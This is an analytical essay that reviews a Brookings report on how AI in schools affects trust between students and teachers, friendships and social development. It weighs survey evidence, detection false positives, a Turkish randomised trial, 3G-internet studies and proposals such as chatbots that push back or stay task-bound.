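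Social setbacks differ from mathematical ones in ways that are at least as important as the similarities. A fraction problem has a right answer and will still be there after a break, whereas a friend may have moved on or may be the one who ought to apologise. Persistence can be the wrong response, as when a child keeps messaging someone who wants to be left alone. Asking for help can deprive a student of practice in mathematics, but it is often the best thing a bullied child can do. A test that counts skipped problems cannot measure the judgment these situations require.

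Carry-over is most plausible when a setback is both academic and social, such as harsh criticism of an essay in front of the class. A student who got the essay from a chatbot can shrug off the criticism more easily than one who wrote it, and so gets less practice at bearing embarrassment and deciding how to respond. But homework is only one of the places where children learn to cope with disappointment. Even a student who relies on a chatbot for essays will probably lose football matches, fail to get a part in the school play and sit exams without AI.

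Children can also hand over the social task itself, in which case the argument doesn't depend on carry-over from schoolwork. Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot to write an apology to a friend, and the friend forgives them. By the reasoning in *Delegating Before Learning*, which concerns professional messages, the teenager would learn that the chatbot is good at apologising and would be no better prepared to do it face to face. But a child who is too nervous to apologise at all may keep a friend by sending the chatbot's version.

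## How AI at school affects trust between students, teachers and classmates

When students use chatbots for homework, teachers start to doubt their students' work, which can damage relationships at school. Teachers' use of AI raises similar doubts among students. The Brookings report lists degraded trust in education as a separate risk from harm to social development, but the loss of trust can affect social development too, because a student who distrusts a teacher is less likely to ask for help or accept criticism. A student who suspects that software wrote the feedback may ignore it.

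### The instructional core

The report judges AI in schools by its effect on the "instructional core", which consists of students, teachers and learning content, and the interaction between them. The slides also include parents. AI diminishes learning if it limits who takes part in the core, weakens their abilities or reduces the interaction between them, and it enriches learning if it does the opposite. Brookings gives these examples in the notes to its slides:

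| Effect on | AI diminishes learning when it | AI enriches learning when it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | makes students lose interest | reaches children in remote areas or helps dyslexic children use materials |
| Abilities | does students' work for them | saves teachers time or helps second-language learners read |
| Interaction | breaks trust between teachers and students, or keeps children on screens instead of with classmates | makes textbooks more interactive or helps teachers respond to struggling students |

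The third test combines two kinds of interaction: with the content and with other people. An interactive textbook brings a student closer to the content, but a student absorbed in it may speak to the teacher less. The slides do not explain how to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other. Interaction between people matters most for social development, so a tool could improve a mathematics lesson and still give children less practice at dealing with others.

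### Teachers who doubt their students' work

In the Brookings interviews, 16% of teachers called the loss of trust "a significant concern", Piedmont Exedra reports. Brookings' tip sheet for parents, *When teachers lose trust in student work* (2026), cites a figure from the Center for Democracy and Technology: in 2024, more than half of American public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 (ages 11 to 18) said AI had made them "more distrustful" of whether students' work was authentic. The tip sheet does not give the sample size. The two figures are compatible because many teachers may have become a little more distrustful without considering it a significant concern.

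The center surveyed teachers again in the summer of 2025, in the survey that also asked students about AI romances. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the results, which come from nationally representative samples. Among teachers, 71% agreed that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was a student's own, and 66% worried about whether they could tell.

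This worry was much more common among teachers who hardly used AI (78%) than among those who used it in seven or more ways (48%). Teachers who know the software well may be better at recognising AI-written work or setting tasks AI cannot do. But teachers who already distrust AI may avoid using it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Teachers have some reason for suspicion. In the same survey, 53% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for homework help without the teacher's permission, so the share who had done so themselves is probably lower. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of more than 1,200 students by RAND, an American research organisation. It found that 62% used AI for homework help, up from 48% a few months earlier. Much of this use may be permitted, but teachers often cannot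 tell from a finished essay.

A teacher may reasonably decide that homework no longer shows what anyone in the class can do, and still like and respect the students. Relationships begin to suffer when the teacher treats individual students as likely cheats. The survey questions about extra work and about telling who wrote an essay measure doubt about homework rather than about students, so they do not show how many relationships have suffered.

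According to the Brookings tip sheet, unauthorised AI use puts teachers in the role of "policing, not teaching", and the hours they spend on detection leave less time for lessons. Mutantfrog, a high school teacher who blogged about the report, complains of being forced into "adversarial roles" against students. Mutantfrog's solution is to have students write every essay in class, on paper, on questions they have not seen before. This gives the teacher little reason to suspect anyone, but students get less practice at writing long pieces over several days.

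The problem persisted into late 2026. Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving found that suspicion over AI was fuelling distrust in schools, according to Ofgang's *3 Ways To Shift AI Mindset From Suspicion to Productivity* (2026). Harvard Graduate School of Education's *The AI Cheating Crisis in Schools Isn't (Only) What You Think* (2026) introduces tools the center has since published, which aim to build understanding and trust over AI use.

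### False accusations

Detection software looks for patterns in a text to estimate whether AI wrote it. Sometimes it flags an honest student's writing, which is called a false positive. Beckermann, summarising the report for teachers, warns that detectors regularly produce false positives and suggests that a false accusation may be the most harmful way of losing trust. Students may also become defensive when their teacher is always looking for cheats, even if nobody has accused them.

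Detection software can also miss students who cheat. As Brookings points out in the tip sheet, students can run AI text through another tool that makes it sound more human. Honest students have no reason to disguise their work this way.

Even a low error rate leads to many false positives when teachers check every essay. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays written without AI. A teacher with 120 students who each write ten such essays a year would see about 12 false positives. A student who writes 40 such essays a year across all subjects would have a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), if the errors were independent.

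Real errors are probably not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing style once is likely to do so again. Laird and colleagues cite a 2023 Stanford article reporting that detectors are biased against non-native English writers. If errors recur for the same students, false positives affect fewer students than the calculation suggests, but those students have to defend themselves repeatedly. Non-native writers may also find it harder to argue their case in English.

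False accusations seem to be less common than suspicion. No more than 17% of the teachers in the 2025 survey said that a student at their school had been accused of cheating with AI when the accusation could not be proven or later turned out to be wrong. More than a third knew of a student who had lost credit for proven cheating. The first figure includes some guilty students whose cheating the school could not prove, and the question did not specify that a detector was involved. Several teachers could also have had the same student in mind. But teachers may never learn that an accusation was false if the student accepts the lower mark.

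### Students who doubt their teachers

Winthrop told Education Week (2026) that students, in turn, do not trust that their teachers are grading work or writing assignments themselves. According to Piedmont Exedra, students trust teachers less when they use AI to create lesson plans and assignments without being open about it.

Beckermann says students were generally content for teachers to plan lessons with AI but disliked getting feedback and grades from it, because it made them feel they were not worth the teacher's time. This distinction makes sense because a lesson plan is for the whole class, whereas a comment on an essay also shows one student that the teacher has read it. An automated comment may be just as accurate, but it does not show that the teacher was interested in the student's work.

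Doubts were wider in the 2025 survey, in which 49% of students and 50% of parents agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class "is not really doing their job". (Beckermann gives the figure as over half, which is slightly too high if it comes from this survey.) But more than 60% of students with disability support plans, and of parents whose children had them, thought it was a good idea for AI to help special education teachers with those plans. So people who object to teachers using AI in general may still accept a use they find helpful.

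Teachers who admit to using AI may immediately lose the respect of students who think it means not doing the job, but they may lose more trust if they hide it and students find out. Students' dislike of secrecy is a reason for teachers to be open about using AI, but it does not show that openness would restore trust.

In the worst case, teachers and students both leave their work to AI. Mutantfrog's tenth graders described a former teacher who used AI to write and mark assignments that the students also completed with AI. Assignments were still being set, completed and marked, but the teacher and students had almost stopped communicating with each other.

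### Do students feel less connected to their teachers?

Half of the high school students Laird and colleagues surveyed agreed that using AI in class made them feel more distant from their teacher. The share was 56% among students who reported four or more uses of AI in their classes, compared with 46 to 48% among those who reported fewer. This difference of about nine points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points if the sample were random.

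Nearly half of the students who reported at most one use of AI in class agreed that it made them feel less connected. Some of them must have had very little experience of AI in class and may have been judging the idea of it. The 50% therefore probably overstates how many students have felt a relationship weaken.

The difference between the groups is better evidence of an effect, but AI may not be the cause. Of the students who reported many uses, 61% had heard of a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) of someone connected with their school, compared with 16% of those who reported few or none. Lesson tools are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The schools may differ in other ways, or some students may notice more of what happens with AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology nonetheless states in its press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*,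 that AI use "is also having negative effects on students". The full report's subtitle more accurately describes schools' use of AI as "connected to" increased risks.

Students with disability support plans were more likely than others to feel less connected (57% compared with 46%). Brookings also sees some of the clearest benefits of AI for these students, such as help with planning and structuring work. A tool that makes a lesson easier to follow can also give a child less reason to talk to the teacher.

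### Classmates and asking for help

In its commentary on the report, Brookings asks, "Why engage with classmates when AI offers frictionless information?" Getting help from a classmate takes some social skill. The student has to admit to being confused, choose somebody who won't laugh and perhaps return the favour later. The classmate has to work out what the student has misunderstood. Students who ask a chatbot instead may finish sooner, but they don't get this practice.

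Classroom studies that compare how students work together with and without AI are hard to find. The 2025 survey offers some evidence about asking for help, but only from teachers, not classmates. It found that 38% of students would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something. The share was 25% among students who reported few or no uses of AI in class and 52% among those who reported many. Students may come to prefer AI as they get used to it, or those who prefer it may notice more opportunities to use it. Their preference also doesn't show how often they stop asking people for help.

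The survey's evidence on classmates is mainly adults' worries. *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* (Vilcarino and Langreo, 2025) reports that 47% of teachers and 50% of parents were concerned about weaker connections between students. They were answering a question about what might happen if students regularly had back-and-forth conversations with AI, including at home. More adults (61% of teachers and 57% of parents) worried that such conversations would harm interpersonal skills such as empathy and resolving conflict. These answers show that the report's concern is widely shared, but they are predictions about students' behaviour.

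AI could reduce or increase discussion in group work. If one member pastes the task into a chatbot, the others have nothing left to discuss. But a group that has to decide whether the chatbot's answer is right may argue more than it would over a textbook. Researchers could test this by giving chatbots to some classes and not others, then counting how often students question one another, explain their ideas and disagree.

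Some students would not otherwise ask anyone for help, so their questions to a chatbot don't replace a conversation. A teacher quoted on Brookings' slides says that neurodivergent students "like the fact that they can ask as many questions as they want". Michigan Public also mentions the privacy that AI offers students who struggle in large groups. Asking a chatbot might give these students enough confidence to speak later, although private help that is always available also makes it easier to avoid speaking up.

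Students can come to distrust each other as well. A student who spends a weekend on an essay and gets a lower mark than a friend who used ChatGPT has good reason to feel cheated. In a shared project, each student may wonder whether their partner did the other half themselves. The available surveys provide little information on how often this happens.

### Do teachers spend the time they save with students?

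The main counterargument is that AI can improve relationships by taking over routine work. In its slides, Brookings lists lesson planning, grading and administration among the tasks AI can do, freeing teachers for individual support and "relationship building". One teacher told the researchers, "AI is my favorite colleague." If this argument is right, children could benefit socially from AI without using it themselves.

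Michigan Public reports the best-known estimate, that teachers who use AI save nearly six hours a week, or about six weeks over a school year. The figure of 5.9 hours comes from a survey of 2,232 public school teachers by Gallup, the American polling company, in March and April 2025. The teachers made the estimate themselves by judging how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to do accurately.

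The average also applies only to teachers who use AI at least weekly. *The AI Dividend* (2025), the Walton Family Foundation's announcement of its survey with Gallup, puts them at 32% of teachers. Averaged over all teachers, their savings come to about 1.9 hours a week. Less frequent users may raise this figure slightly.

Nobody seems to have measured how teachers use the time they save with AI. The Walton Family Foundation's announcement says only that teachers "can then reinvest" it in other areas. DevX quotes a stronger claim from the study, that teachers do reinvest it in more personalised instruction, deeper feedback and better communication with parents. On another page, *Six Weeks*, the foundation asked teachers how they would use the time to support students. Their answers show good intentions, but a teacher who means to talk to struggling students may spend the time on paperwork.

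Teachers may spend some of the time AI saves them checking for cheating, since most teachers in the 2025 survey said AI had added to that burden. Mutantfrog expects heavier workloads or staff cuts to cancel any gains. Other teachers may go home earlier, which could help their students if the teachers become more patient or stay in the profession as a result.

Teachers are fairly optimistic. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 55% agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with students. The share was 74% among teachers who used AI in many ways and 33% among those who hardly used it. NPR's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) contrasts this optimism with the views of students, who were more likely to feel less connected to their teachers if AI was common at their school. The teachers and students were separate samples, so they were not describing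 the same classrooms.

Both groups could still be right, because the effect on relationships depends on which work the teacher hands over to AI. A teacher who uses it for worksheets loses little personal contact with students and can spend the saved time with them. But students value the contact they get through comments on their essays, so a teacher who automates those comments would have to spend the saved time talking with students just to make up for the loss.

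The strongest evidence on how teachers' use of AI affects students comes from a randomised trial that Barshay (2026) describes in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. For ten weeks in spring 2025, some teachers had a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, which they used mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

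Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important than other students did. The drop in motivation was modest, but larger when the teacher had already been using AI more heavily. Average exam results did not change, but students did worse and became less confident if their teacher's classes had previously got lower marks. Sungu suspects that teachers lost their "personal voice" by using generated material, and that weaker teachers were more likely to use it unrevised.

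The trial gives reason to doubt that teachers will use saved time to build better relationships with students. If they had spent much of it with students, the students might have enjoyed their classes more. But the researchers did not observe lessons, and a student can find a class dull and still trust the teacher. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial tested access to this assistant rather than AI in general. In a similar trial, researchers could ask teachers to keep a diary of their time and ask students how well their teachers know them, which would show whether teachers spend any of the saved time on students.

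## How the report concludes that risks outweigh benefits

The Turkish trial found a convenience for teachers and a modest loss of motivation among their students. Burns and her co-authors had to weigh such benefits and harms for children's education as a whole. According to Brookings's web page for the report, they concluded that the risks "overshadow" the benefits at this point in AI's trajectory.

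The number of items on each side did not decide this, because the slides list six benefits and six risks. The benefits are wider access to education, saved time, better learning outcomes, personalised lessons, accessibility and better assessment. The authors argue that the risks differ from these in nature. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The benefits add to learning that already works.
2. The risks damage the abilities and relationships that children need in order to learn.
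3. Children with damaged abilities or relationships cannot make full use of the benefits.
4. The risks therefore weigh more, at least for now.

The description of the benefits as "additive" comes from fitzyhistory. Brookings itself writes that the risks undermine "foundational development" and "may prevent" the benefits from being realised. It is blunter in the Chinese edition of its summary, where it says that the harm clearly exceeds the good. Piedmont Exedra is also blunter, reporting the conclusion that AI's productivity gains cannot make up for the damage.

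According to the Brookings slides, the risks undermine both students' relationships and their ability to learn, and students need both to benefit from AI. In the summary's only example of a risk blocking a benefit, even good AI materials lose much of their value when teachers and students stop trusting each other. The evidence of harm is stronger for learning, where researchers have compared exam results, than for relationships. The conclusion that risks outweigh benefits could therefore hold without the social risk, but it would be much harder to defend if the social risk were the only one.

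### Benefits that are more than extras

The claim that benefits only add to existing learning is true of a teacher's worksheets but not of the report's example from Afghanistan, where the Taliban bar girls from formal education after primary school. The School of Leadership, Afghanistan (SOLA), a girls' boarding school that moved from Kabul to Rwanda in 2021, runs a free learning program on WhatsApp. According to a passage of the report quoted by Michigan Public, the program used AI to digitise the Afghan curriculum and create lessons from it in Dari, Pashto and English.

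KabulNow's *Online Learning Cannot Replace Classrooms for Afghan Girls, Shabana Basij-Rasikh Says* (2026) reports that the program reaches more than 40,000 learners, 85% of them inside Afghanistan. For girls with no school to attend, its lessons are the basis of their education. Because many families have irregular electricity and internet access, a chatbot sends short videos, recordings and documents in small sections, followed by questions.

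Chatbots may also help girls emotionally. According to fitzyhistory, the report describes them as both tutors and emotional lifelines for isolated girls and young women. A chatbot can hardly replace time with classmates for a girl who isn't allowed to have any. The number of learners does not show how many turn to a chatbot for comfort, or how much it helps. Basij-Rasikh, SOLA's co-founder, says online learning cannot replace classrooms, and a girl studying alone on a phone still has nobody her own age to work or argue with.

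Piedmont Exedra gives an estimate that 250 million young people lack reliable access to learning content. AI could reach only some of them, since Brookings limits this benefit to places with adequate infrastructure and technology. But even a small share of 250 million would be many children getting something basic from AI.

Support for neurodivergent students can also be more than an extra. A teacher quoted on the slides has many such students who struggle with timing, pacing and structure, and says they find AI very helpful for planning their work once someone has shown them suitable prompts. AVID Open Access' *The AI Teaching Dividend* adds that AI "can expand inclusiveness". Help with planning may have a social benefit too, because a student who understands what a task requires can take part in a group. This is plausible, but one teacher's account does not show how often it happens.

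There is now some experimental evidence of social benefits. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed research on AI in education for Stanford University in November 2026, found that tools designed to support well-being can improve college students' resilience, social connection and social confidence. The tools had no effect on the researchers' measures of depression, anxiety and stress. Most of this research appeared too late for Brookings to consider. The studies tested purpose-built tools with young adults, but resilience and social connection are among the things Brookings fears AI will weaken.

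Some risks are not foundational. A data breach at a school can harm a child for years without making the child worse at reading or friendship. The contrast between additive benefits and foundational risks is therefore a generalisation with important exceptions on both sides.

### Whether damage blocks the benefits

Some benefits depend on the foundations that Brookings describes. A student who gives up quickly will get little from a tutoring program that offers hints, and one who distrusts the teacher may ignore good advice about how to use it. But software that reads text aloud helps a dyslexic child whether or not the child gets on with classmates, and AI can save a teacher an hour on emails to parents regardless of the students' social skills.

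The number of children affected also matters. If AI companions harmed the social development of one student in 20, that would not directly stop the other 19 from learning with AI. Lost trust can affect students who did nothing wrong, because a teacher who has caught three students cheating may begin to doubt the whole class. Trust is therefore an unusual case, as well as the report's best example of a harm that can limit AI's benefits for other students.

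The benefits of AI can also be smaller than they look. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a 2026 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that students often produce better work with AI, but that the gains frequently disappear and sometimes reverse when they lose access to it. This supports the Brookings report's conclusion that the risks outweigh the benefits, even if AI does not damage children's foundational development.

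### Narrow and wide use

Burns and colleagues write on their slides that the benefits "appear to accrue" from narrow use of AI, with checked content and sound teaching, and the risks from wide, open-ended use. The conclusion that risks outweigh benefits therefore compares the good results of one kind of use with the bad results of another.

A full comparison would cover both results of both kinds of use. The table gives examples of each.

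| Kind of use | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Reading support, tutoring, faster lesson planning | Duller lessons, less contact with the teacher |
| Wide | Answers to private questions, help with planning, company for an isolated child | Copied homework, flattery, attachment to a chatbot |

The Brookings report mainly weighs the benefits of narrow use against the risks of wide use, though it also discusses a risk of narrow use, that students lose trust in teachers who use AI secretly. But a school deciding whether to buy an AI reading tutor needs to know the benefits and risks of that tutor, and the dangers of a companion app at home should hardly affect its decision.

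The terms are also somewhat circular. If sound teaching is part of what makes use narrow, it is no surprise that narrow use helps students learn. Brookings similarly traces the harm to "overreliance", which already means relying on something too much. To test the distinction, researchers would have to classify each use by features they can observe beforehand, such as whether an adult is present or the tool gives full answers, and then measure the results.

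The evidence so far favours specialised tools less clearly than the distinction suggests. Walker and colleagues found that educational AI tools do not always outperform general-purpose chatbots. For example, undergraduates benefited from a general-purpose chatbot in Contractor and Reyes' experiment and in another American study. How students use AI seems to matter more than the type of tool. They are more likely to learn when they use it to understand something than when it produces their work, although neither use helps consistently.

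The verdict could still be right about the present if wide use is much more common than narrow use. The slides list surveys in which 91% of American respondents aged 13 to 17 had used generative AI in their personal lives, and 95% of South Koreans aged 13 to 19 and 58% of Argentines aged 9 to 17 had used ChatGPT. These figures show how many young people have tried the software, but they count a child who once asked it for a joke the same as one who confides in it every night. To work out the balance, the report would need the hours children spend on each kind of use and the effect of an hour of each.

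### Counting responses

In the report, 56% of responses named harms and 44% named benefits, which seems to bear on the verdict, but this count doesn't measure how large the harms or benefits are. For example, "It saves me time on emails" and "my students can no longer read a chapter" would each count as one response.

The split is also closer than one might expect from a premortem. Of the three research questions on the slides, one is about risks, one is about reducing them, and only one is about benefits. People who have just discussed what could go wrong will probably mention more harms than they otherwise would. If the interviewers had started with what was going well, the majority might have been on the other side.

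Even perfect figures for how many students gain and lose would not settle whether the risks outweigh the benefits. Suppose that AI sets 20 students out of 1,000 back a whole ten-month school year and gives 600 others an extra month of learning each. Adding up the months favours AI, with 600 gained and 200 lost, but someone could reasonably oppose it if they think a lost year harms a child far more than an extra month helps. The emphasis on foundations suggests that Burns and her co-authors lean towards this second view, but they would have to say how much more a foundational loss counts before readers could check their conclusion.

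### The precedent of mobile internet

*3G Internet and Human Capital Development* (Jain and Stemper, 2024), which Brookings cites in its summary, is the report's best evidence that a popular technology can harm both learning and friendship. The two economists revised the paper in September 2025 and added more detail about students' lives.

Jain and Stemper took their test scores from PISA, an international test that 15-year-olds take in mathematics, reading and science. PISA records whether a school is in a village, town, city or large city, but not its exact location. So they calculated the share of people who had 3G in each type of community in each country, such as Italian towns, in the year before each test. This gave them 291 combinations of country and community type.

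Simply comparing places with and without 3G would be misleading, because richer places tended to get it first. The researchers instead compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If Italian towns got 3G before Italian villages, and scores in the towns then fell relative to those in the villages, the method attributes the relative fall to 3G. In simplified form, their equation is:

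score = γ × 3G coverage + student and school characteristics + country-and-community effect + community-and-year effect + country-and-year effect + error

γ (gamma) is the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage. The three effects before the error term remove lasting differences between, say, Italian towns and villages, worldwide changes in towns or villages, and anything that affected a whole country in a given year, such as a recession. The table shows the main results from the revised version of Jain and Stemper (2025).

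| Outcome | Estimated effect of full 3G coverage |
|---|---|
| Time online | 5 more hours a week, about 4 of them outside school |
| Mathematics | 0.07 standard deviations lower |
| Reading | 0.05 standard deviations lower |
| Science | 0.04 standard deviations lower |
| Sense of belonging and ease of making friends | 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations lower |

Jain and Stemper equate the fall in test scores to about a quarter of a year of learning. The social effects were larger in standard deviations, but they come from students' own answers to questions that PISA did not ask everywhere or every year.

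The method works only if scores in the different places would have followed similar paths without 3G. The data support this assumption because scores in places about to get 3G were not already falling behind. When the researchers randomly shuffled the 3G histories among places, only 2 of 600 estimates showed a larger fall in scores than the real one. Their other method, which used lightning strikes and older phone networks to predict where 3G would spread, gave larger but much less precise estimates that were consistent with no effect.

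By contrast, *Impact of 3G Mobile Internet on Education in Brazil* (Bessone, Dahis and Ho, 2023) found no effect on the test scores of fifth or ninth graders. It could rule out effects as small as 0.01 standard deviations two years after 3G arrived. Jain and Stemper point out that the Brazilian study used average scores for each municipality rather than individual scores. But a fall of 0.05 standard deviations across a municipality should still show up in its average, so the disagreement is real. The Brazilian study provides no evidence about friendship.

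*The Effects of Computers on Children's Social Development and School Participation* (2016) describes an earlier experiment that did measure social life. It randomly assigned home computers to some of more than 1,000 Californian children in grades 6 to 10. Those who got one were more likely to use a social networking site, but they also reported spending more time communicating with friends and seeing them in person. The computers did not displace sports or other after-school activities. Parents can supervise a family computer more easily than a phone, which may partly explain the difference.

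Brookings cites the 3G study for the premise that a new technology does not improve education merely by spreading, and the study supports this. It also supports Winthrop's emphasis on what happens outside school, where students spent most of their extra time online. But test scores fell mainly outside high-income countries, and the estimated effect was close to zero in the 33 countries that were already rich in 2000.

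Evidence about phones is a weaker guide to how chatbots affect friendship. Jain and Stemper found that 3G increased daily use of social media but did not significantly change how often students chatted online or played computer games. They suspect that passive consumption is part of the problem. Talking to a chatbot is not passive and involves no other children to envy or feel excluded by, so it could do less harm than social media. It could also do more, because a chatbot can replace a confidant as well as taking up a child's time.

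Phones also changed whole groups of friends at once. A teenager without a phone could feel left out when everyone else was on one, and a study of entire towns captures this effect. If a few students in a class confide in chatbots, the others may hardly notice. The difference is even clearer for schoolwork, because 3G made students 6 percentage points less likely to use the internet for it, whereas homework is one of their main uses for chatbots. According to the slides, ChatGPT use falls during the summer.

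### How much evidence the authors had

Burns and her colleagues admit that rigorous long-term studies are scarce. They also write that nobody, including the people who create AI, can predict its dangers or benefits with complete accuracy.

A separate review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), examined the 818 papers in Stanford's collection of research on AI in education as of October 2025, just after the Brookings interviews ended. Only 20 provided strong evidence of cause and effect, mostly from randomised experiments. Fourteen of these studied students' use of AI, seven in universities and seven in high schools outside the United States. Only three of the 20 measured social or emotional outcomes, and the review describes the effect of AI on children's social and emotional development as "largely unexamined".

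The evidence has grown quickly since then. By the end of June 2026, Walker's team counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence among the 1,686 in the collection, including 11 on social or emotional outcomes. Many of the new social findings concern tools built for well-being. The reviewers still found little on what a school would most want to know, how routine use of AI for learning affects students socially. Their collection covers education research, so it may omit psychology experiments on loneliness or flattery, but most of those experiments tested adults.

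Brookings reviewed more than 400 articles and studies. Stanford found only 20 strong experiments on AI in schools among twice as many papers, so very few of the studies Brookings reviewed can have been strong experiments. This weakens the case for the benefits as much as the case for the risks, so a school that rejects the Brookings conclusion for lack of evidence has no better grounds for assuming that AI helps.

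According to the National Education Policy Center, Penuel finds in his review that the authors are reluctant to decide whether future benefits could meaningfully outweigh the current risks. They could fairly answer that their study describes what will happen if AI continues on its present course, and that the future depends on what people do. But a government planning for the next ten years has to choose between improving how schools use AI and keeping it out of them, and it can't judge from a verdict limited to the present whether improvement would be enough.

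The report's verdict could be defended as a precaution. If harm to a child's development is hard to undo, while the benefits of AI can wait a few years, it makes sense to be careful before the long-term studies arrive. This argument is much stronger for an American teenager with good teachers than for an Afghan girl who has no school, because the girl loses years of education by waiting. It also depends on how permanent the harm is, and the report calls the damage "fixable". The argument holds if this means that adults can still change how children use AI, but not if it means that children who have fallen behind can readily catch up, because then the harm is not hard enough to undo to support the verdict.

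## What the report proposes to protect social development

Burns and her co-authors call the damage fixable and make 12 recommendations, grouped under the headings Prosper, Prepare and Protect. Most concern teaching, training, funding or privacy. Four could directly protect children's social development: build chatbots that challenge their users, stop designing platforms to maximise the time people spend on them, help families manage AI at home, and study how AI affects children's development. Brookings repeated all 12 in a brief in March 2026.

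### Chatbots that push back

Brookings asks technology companies to design "antagonistic" AI, meaning chatbots that "challenge, critique, and productively disagree with users". In Winthrop's example, such a chatbot might tell the child that most people have to wash dishes, or ask how the parents would describe the argument. The child would hear another point of view and get some practice at being contradicted.

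Brookings wants companies to replace chatbots' approval with criticism. It supports the idea with a single preprint from 2024 and cites no trial with children. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer better support because they compared the two approaches. Adults apologised more often after discussing a dispute with a critical chatbot than with a flattering one.

That result comes from single conversations about fairly minor disputes, so it does not show that a child who argues with a chatbot for a year will get better at arguing with friends. Arguing with software is also easier, because the child cannot hurt anyone's feelings and can close the window at any time.

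A chatbot trained to disagree will sometimes disagree with a child who is right. For example, it may tell a bullied child to consider the bully's point of view. Companies would have to teach it when to challenge a child and when to accept what the child says, which is harder than making it less agreeable.

Children may also avoid a chatbot that argues with them. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that many adults would. Schools can choose their students' software, and Brookings suggests that antagonistic models may be particularly useful in education. But Winthrop sees most of the danger at home, where a child can open another app.

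The same recommendation includes tools that make students think before they get help. For example, a writing program might prompt a student to find three weaknesses in an essay before it gives feedback. Such tools are meant to reduce the harm from effortless help, and the experiments with chatbots that gave hints instead of answers provide some support for them. It is unknown whether they also help children cope with trouble between friends.

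### Keeping AI to a task

*The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Society for Research in Child Development, instead recommends keeping children's AI "task-bound", which means that it should help with a defined task and avoid open-ended, friend-like conversation. If a social or emotional problem comes up, the system should direct the child to real-world relationships and trusted adults.

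The two approaches are compatible in schoolwork, where a chatbot can criticize a weak argument in a history essay without acting as a friend. They differ when a child brings up a dispute at home, such as one over the dishes. A chatbot built to Brookings' design would argue with the child, while one that followed SRCD's advice would suggest talking to the parents or another adult and then return to the homework.

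Brookings' approach deals with flattery but keeps the child talking to the chatbot, perhaps for longer if the chatbot argues well. SRCD's approach also limits the child's attachment to the chatbot and the time it takes away from being with other people. SRCD's is the safer default, because the chatbot doesn't have to decide who is right in a quarrel it knows little about.

SRCD acknowledges that some young people ask AI about relationships and health because they are reluctant to raise these subjects with adults. If a chatbot sends them away, those who have no adult they trust may have nobody to ask.

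SRCD sees a use for AI in helping children, including autistic children, practise communication, if the practice is structured and suits their age. Both SRCD and Brookings might accept a role-play in which the chatbot plays an annoyed parent for ten minutes and then gives feedback.

Neither organisation cites a trial of how its approach affects children's friendships. The closest evidence for SRCD's approach is the experiment led by Pilyoung Kim, in which adolescents felt less close to the chatbot that stated it had no feelings. Kim also co-wrote SRCD's brief with three others, so the experiment and the brief are not independent.

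### Platforms that do not compete for children's time

Brookings argues that companies and investors measure success by how long people stay on a platform, regardless of what they do there. One education company told the researchers that AI had nearly halved the time teachers needed for administrative reports, but its board complained that teachers were using the product less.

Brookings wants governments to set safety standards for online services that children use, and investors to reward products for being useful rather than for the time people spend on them. Companies would test products before release, enforce breaks and monitor for signs that a user is withdrawing from other people. These measures could reduce children's attachment to chatbots and the time chatbots take away from friends.

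The evidence is stronger for attachment, since the experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a plainer chatbot design would weaken it, at least in adults. But Brookings cites no study in which a break or a different business model led children to see more of their friends. A child whose chatbot switches off after an hour might watch videos instead.

### Help for families

Brookings criticises companies for leaving busy families to do much of the work of keeping children safe, but it also asks a lot of families itself. It proposes that parents explain why an AI friend is not a companion in the way a person is, agree limits on screen time, review what their children do online and set a good example. Parent networks, paediatricians' associations, religious leaders and sports coaches would pass on safety information.

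The Brookings report lists guides for parents but gives no evidence that they change how children use chatbots. Explaining the problem may not be enough, since warning adults about flattery did not reliably change how they saw their own disputes.

Time limits are more promising, because they work even if the child does not accept the explanation. They help social development only if the child spends the freed time with people, so a parent who also invites a friend over is more likely to succeed. Reading a child's chats is riskier. It might reveal an unhealthy attachment, but a teenager who finds out may confide in the parent less, which the parent quoted on Brookings' slides feared.

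### Research on children's development

Research can show which of the other measures protect children. Brookings wants researchers to find out when chatbots help people with social difficulties and when they lead to dependence or less contact with others. It also wants funders to pay for long-term studies and quick ones, which could influence products before habits form.

The report proposes that governments consider studying AI used by nearly all schoolchildren the way they study new drugs, with clinical trials and public labels for proven harms. Unlike a drug in a trial, however, a chatbot can be changed by its company several times in a school year, so trials of particular features, such as flattery or memory, would stay useful for longer than trials of particular products.

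Where experiments would be unethical, Brookings suggests applying the Bradford Hill criteria, which medical researchers use to judge whether a link is causal. The criteria include whether the exposure came before the harm and whether more exposure goes with more harm. The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, for example, offers weak evidence that the exposure came before the harm.

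SRCD makes a more specific funding request, asking Congress to direct new money through the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Institute of Education Sciences. Even well-funded research may come too late for some children. In a commentary on AI toys, *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact with AI* (Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2025), five specialists warn that today's infants and toddlers will have passed several sensitive periods of development before the first studies are finished. They call for regulation now but leave specific proposals to policy experts.

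### Who should do what

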